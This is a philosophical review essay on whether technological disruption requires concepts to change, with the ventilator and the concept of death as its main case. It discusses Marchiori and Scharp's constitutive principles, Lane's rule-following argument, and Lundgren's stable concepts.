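Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp came closest to replying directly to Löhr in a 2024 paper. They cite his 2023 paper only in passing, but they propose a criterion for when a concept has changed, which would answer his question if it worked. Marchiori returned to the matter in a footnote to her later paper with Joseph Sta. Maria. Other philosophers' work on rule-following, moral change, moral guidance and the design of durable concepts also has consequences for whether disruption requires concepts to change, though it was not written as a reply to Löhr.

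### Disruption without uncertainty

Marchiori and Scharp discuss Löhr's 2022 definition, on which disruption leaves people uncertain about when a word or concept applies. They think that, as a general definition, it excludes some disruptions and includes some cases that aren't disruptions. They acknowledge that he stipulated it for only one paper and that their criticisms may not apply to him.

In the early 1990s, astronomers hypothesised that bodies similar to planets orbit other stars. According to Marchiori and Scharp, planets by definition orbited the sun, so everyone agreed that these bodies were not planets, and no other category fitted them either. Nobody was uncertain how to classify them, but astronomers lacked a concept for them, so they introduced "exoplanet".

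Another of their examples comes from logic. If a soup is hot and contains either peas or beans, then either it is hot and contains peas or it is hot and contains beans. Quantum mechanics led some philosophers, including Putnam, to doubt whether this pattern of reasoning always holds. Marchiori and Scharp call this a disruption of "and" and "or", words that have uses other than classifying things. Lane (2025) answers in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* that quantum logic never won enough support to count as a real disruption.

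Finally, in 2011 physicists on the OPERA project measured some neutrinos as travelling faster than light. People were unsure whether the concept of faster-than-light motion applied to the particles, until the cause of the measurement turned out to be a badly attached fibre-optic cable. Marchiori and Scharp take this as uncertainty without disruption, but the case does not fit Löhr's definition. The physicists knew what counts as travelling faster than light and were unsure only how fast these neutrinos had gone, like a shopper who doesn't know whether a breeder altered her tomato.

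### Constitutive principles

Marchiori and Scharp instead define disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. On their account, a concept *changes* only when people add it, eliminate it or alter one of its constitutive principles. They agree with Löhr that a disruption can pass without any concept changing.

A constitutive principle is one built into a concept, and you can test for one by considering what you would think if someone denied it. If someone sincerely tells you that dogs are not animals, you have some reason to think that she means something else by "dog". That reason is not conclusive, because she might mean the same as you and have very strange beliefs about dogs. Constitutive principles are therefore looser than traditional definitions. People can have a concept without believing all its principles,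 and a principle can even be false. Our everyday concept of time, for instance, includes the principle that whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on the observer. Physicists know that this is wrong, but the concept still works well enough for everyday purposes such as catching trains.

This looseness helps with Williamson's logician, who won't accept that every vixen is a vixen. His refusal gives us a reason to think he means something different, until he explains his views about "every".

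The account also distinguishes two kinds of disruption. In a *conflict*, a known fact contradicts a constitutive principle. In a *gap*, people need to classify something at a certain level of precision and have no concept that lets them do so. Astronomers faced both with Pluto. They had supposed there were only a few planets, then found many objects similar to Pluto beyond Neptune. In 2006 they resolved the conflict by voting that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. They filled the resulting gap with the concept of a dwarf planet.

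A disruption is more urgent when people cannot combine existing concepts as a stopgap. Marchiori and Scharp class the ventilator as a severe disruption for this reason, since nobody can combine "alive" and "dead". By contrast, when photography and sensational journalism prompted lawyers to develop the concept of privacy in 1890, people could already describe roughly what was at stake by combining concepts such as dignity, liberty and anonymity.

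### Death in four stages

They divide the history of the ventilator as follows:

1. Before the ventilator, it was a constitutive principle that people are dead if and only if they are not breathing on their own. Doctors also treated anyone whose heart was obviously beating as not dead.
2. The ventilator produced patients who could not breathe on their own but whose hearts were beating. They seemed to be both dead and not dead, which is a conflict.
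3. Experts redefined death as the loss of brain activity. This removed the conflict by making the patients dead.
4. "Dead" now covered people with beating hearts as well as people without, and transplant surgeons needed to tell them apart. This was a gap, and the concept of brain death filled it.

On this account, concepts changed twice. This also explains why Hopster said the ventilator caused an overlap between life and death while Löhr thought it had revealed a gap, since each was right about a different stage.

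Marchiori and Scharp say that they are idealising the history, but their explanation depends on the order of events. Mollaret and Goulon introduced *coma dépassé* in 1959 without claiming that the patients were dead. Doctors therefore had a name for these patients nine years before the Harvard committee's report, and before the gap in the fourth stage was supposed to exist. Van de Poel and colleagues also give a different history, in which the committee considered redefining death but ended by proposing the new notion of brain death. If so, Löhr's gap would not require death to have been redefined first.

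The first stage is doubtful too. From the late 1920s, machines called iron lungs kept polio patients breathing. Some of these patients could not breathe unaided, but they could talk, and nobody took them for dead. If a nurse in 1940 had said that a girl in an iron lung was alive, nobody would have wondered what she meant by "alive". By Marchiori and Scharp's own test, then, breathing unaided was not constitutive of being alive.

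The principle about heartbeat is a better candidate, because a doctor who declared a patient dead despite a strong pulse would have puzzled everyone. If Marchiori and Scharp relied on that principle alone, they could still say that the concept of death changed. But ventilated patients would have been alive by the old standard, so there would have been no contradiction. The pressure to redefine death would have come from what people wanted to do with these patients.

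### Which principles are constitutive?

The criterion gives us something to look for, but the test does not clearly separate constitutive principles from very familiar facts. If a man says that no dog has ever barked, you have some reason to think that he means something else by "dog". Yet barking seems to be a fact everyone knows about dogs, not part of what it is to be one. Marchiori and Scharp add that people who use a concept presuppose its constitutive principles and expect others to do the same, but people also presuppose that dogs bark. If familiar facts count as constitutive, a community changes a concept whenever it gives up a sufficiently obvious belief, and hardly any changes are merely changes of conception.

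The test is hard to apply, as the case of exoplanets shows. In the 1690s the astronomer Christiaan Huygens speculated about planets around other stars. If an astronomer had done the same in 1990, her colleagues would not have suspected that she was using "planet" in an unusual sense. So orbiting the sun was probably never a constitutive principle, and astronomers needed a new concept less than Marchiori and Scharp suppose. Marchiori and Scharp also follow the philosopher David Chalmers in treating "information privacy" as a separate concept rather than a conception of privacy, but they don't say which constitutive principle makes it separate.

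A further difficulty is that their definition of a concept is broader than the criterion for conceptual change. They adopt Machery's definition, which equates a concept with stored information that people use by default in their thinking. Taken alone, this definition makes most conceptions count as concepts. A gardener who learns that some tomatoes are purple has changed her stored information, but she doesn't meet the criterion for conceptual change, because no neighbour would have wondered what she meant by "tomato".

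The definition and the criterion are compatible if constitutive principles determine which concept a body of information belongs to, while the rest of the information can vary. But the rest is then what Rawls and Dworkin called a conception, so Marchiori and Scharp still face a version of Löhr's question, which is whether "a beating heart means life" belonged to the principles or to the rest. Inferentialists likewise have to ask which inferences determine the concept and which can vary.

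In their 2026 paper, Marchiori and Sta. Maria identify concepts by their functions. On that view, a brain-based concept of death may be the same concept as the heart-based one if it does the same job, whereas Marchiori and Scharp had counted the redefinition as a change of concept. Marchiori and Sta. Maria also compare Plato, who wanted a single definition of the good, with Confucius, who told a talkative student that a good person is hesitant to speak and another student that goodness is caring for others. They acknowledge in a footnote that whether the concept of good has lasted, or only a Platonic and a Confucian conception of it, depends on one's theory of concepts. This is probably the most direct answer to Löhr's question in the field, though they were not replying to him.

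### Going on in the same way

Lane's argument casts doubt on the assumption that there is a discoverable fact about whether people have kept the same concept. The paper is mainly about social disruption, which some philosophers explain as a lack of moral knowledge that sets off a difficult and often heated inquiry. Lane thinks such inquiry is healthy, and that disruption is worse because people lose the background agreement about how to use their concepts that lets them argue productively.

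One might explain that agreement by supposing that we have all grasped the same rules, which determine in advance how to apply a word to every new case. If that were right, Löhr's question would have a definite answer, because the doctors who declared ventilated patients dead would have either followed the rule for "dead" or departed from it.

Lane rejects this picture with arguments from Ludwig Wittgenstein. To know whether we are applying a rule correctly to a new case, we would need another rule to interpret the first, and then another to interpret that one. A person's own sense of having understood the rule can't justify what she does either, because then whatever seemed right to her would be right. Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Nothing in her past sums shows that by "plus" she meant addition rather than an operation that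 gives the same results for smaller numbers but gives 5 for 57 and 68.

On what Lane calls the "language-game" picture, a community's shared practice of judging determines whether someone is going on in the same way. When a technology disrupts that practice, people resolve the disruption by reaching agreement again, often without being able to say beforehand what would count as correct. If they come to accept a proposal, it counts as having been the right way to go on all along. This account does not require concepts to change, since people could agree to keep their old usage, but it implies that in 1968 there was not yet an answer to whether calling ventilated patients dead continued the old practice.

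The worry is that a community could then never be mistaken about whether its concepts had changed. Simon Blackburn objected that this view of rules only moves the problem from the individual to the group, because being right would now consist only in the group's shared impression of being right. Lane replies that people justify themselves only to one another, so an individual can be wrong by the community's standards, but the question of whether the community as a whole is wrong does not arise. This reply preserves the difference between a competent doctor and an incompetent one. But it does not help anyone who thinks that the people of 2080 might all agree that they had *discovered* that robots are persons when they had only started using "person" differently.

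Löhr's own position partly agrees with this. Lane quotes him as saying that resolving a classificatory conflict takes a "collective decision", though Lane would often rather call it collective recognition, since people may not choose a classification by weighing reasons. Lane also reports Löhr's suggestion that a concept changes when its relations to the concepts around it change. This supports reading Löhr's advice to stop focusing on individual conceptual change as advice to study networks of concepts. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, Van de Poel similarly argues that people can design specific concepts but can change generic ones only by working on a larger repertoire.

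But if any change in a concept's relations changes the concept, then even a better test for death gives us a new concept of death. Löhr, like the inferentialists, would have to say which relations count, or accept that it matters little whether a single concept has changed.

### Concepts and moral guidance

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Jon Rueda and Robin Hillenbrink ask what concepts contribute when technology changes morality. For example, the concept of brain death connected what ventilators had made possible to rules about switching off machines and removing organs. In vitro fertilisation allowed more people to have children, and advocates used the concept of reproductive autonomy to argue that these people had a right to do so.

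The paper distinguishes three claims:

- *Weak*: concepts often mediate moral change, but some moral changes are only changes in behaviour.
- *Moderate*: concepts always mediate moral change, because it involves applying concepts such as duty or permission differently.
- *Strong*: moral change also requires people to modify a moral concept or acquire a new one.

Only the strong claim requires concepts to change. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the moderate claim plausible but don't fully defend any of the three. They put the moderate claim in terms of changed "application conditions", which blurs the line between it and the strong one. If smartphones give us a duty to answer messages promptly, we have one more duty, but what makes something a duty may not have changed. The moderate claim is distinct only if it is about changes in what a concept applies to. Their example of ownership is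 harder to classify. People who start to talk of owning things in virtual worlds may be extending the old concept or acquiring a new one of digital ownership. The answer depends on the same unsolved problem of when concepts are identical.

According to the abstract of Halsband's *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (2025), philosophers often overstate how far conceptual engineering can resolve disruptions. A concept such as brain death can guide doctors and relatives only if it addresses the underlying moral considerations. Halsband recommends reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

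Halsband seems right about the ventilator. A hospital could define brain death precisely and still not know whether its surgeons may take a brain-dead patient's heart. Calling the patient dead seems to settle the matter only for people who already think that surgeons may take hearts from the dead and that this kind of death is the kind that matters. The hospital faces the same moral question whether it has changed its concept of death, added another concept or merely adopted a new test. Halsband's argument starts from a case of conceptual engineering, but its main point does not depend on the concept of death having changed.

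### Concepts designed to last

Björn Lundgren argues in *Undisruptable or stable concepts* (2024) that we can design concepts to withstand new technologies, moral criticism and counterexamples. His case study is the definition of information security that Lundgren and Möller proposed in *Defining Information Security* (2017). Roughly, information is secure for someone when access to it is appropriate to that person's needs. The definition mentions no locks, passwords or other devices that might become obsolete. It also allows the same arrangement to be secure for an intelligence agency and insecure for the citizens whose messages the agency reads.

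Lundgren presented the idea at a workshop that Löhr and Hopster organised, *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2022). In the abstract of his talk, he admits that a stable concept to some extent "pushes the issues to the application of the concept". For example, a hospital that starts storing its records online may have to rethink who should be able to see which records, even though it still means the same thing by "secure". In Löhr's terms, people would go on revising their conception while the concept stayed fixed. Lundgren's proposal therefore does not require concepts to change, and he intends it to keep them stable.

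A definition with this kind of stability can be uninformative. We could define a dead person as someone whom it is appropriate to treat as dead. No ventilator would disrupt that definition, but it would not have helped Schwab decide what to do in 1954. Lundgren defines security in terms of access, which is more informative. Marchiori and Sta. Maria object that he seems to treat stability as all or nothing, when most concepts resist pressure to some degree.

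### Evidence from surveys and texts

None of these authors reports a survey or a study of a large body of texts that tries to tell changed meaning from changed belief in a case involving technology, though related methods exist. Hopster and colleagues cite computational work on shifts in word meaning and on changing values in debates about energy technologies. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, review research on scientific concepts that draws on ethnography, cognitive science and the digital humanities.

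Such methods would be difficult to apply to Löhr's question. Programs that track meaning usually represent a word by the words that occur near it. After 1968, "death" presumably occurred near "brain" more often, but this would have happened whether doctors had changed what they meant by the word or only their opinion about who was dead. The survey of neurologists that De Georgia mentions has the same limitation, because it recorded which test they accepted but not what they thought it tested for.

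A better survey might ask whether a patient in 1940 with a beating heart and a destroyed brain was already dead. Among people who accept brain death today, those who answer yes treat it as a discovery about death, while those who answer no, because "dead" did not cover such patients then, treat it as a change in meaning. The answers would show how people now understand their own history, but they could be wrong about it, and the doctors of 1940 can no longer be surveyed.
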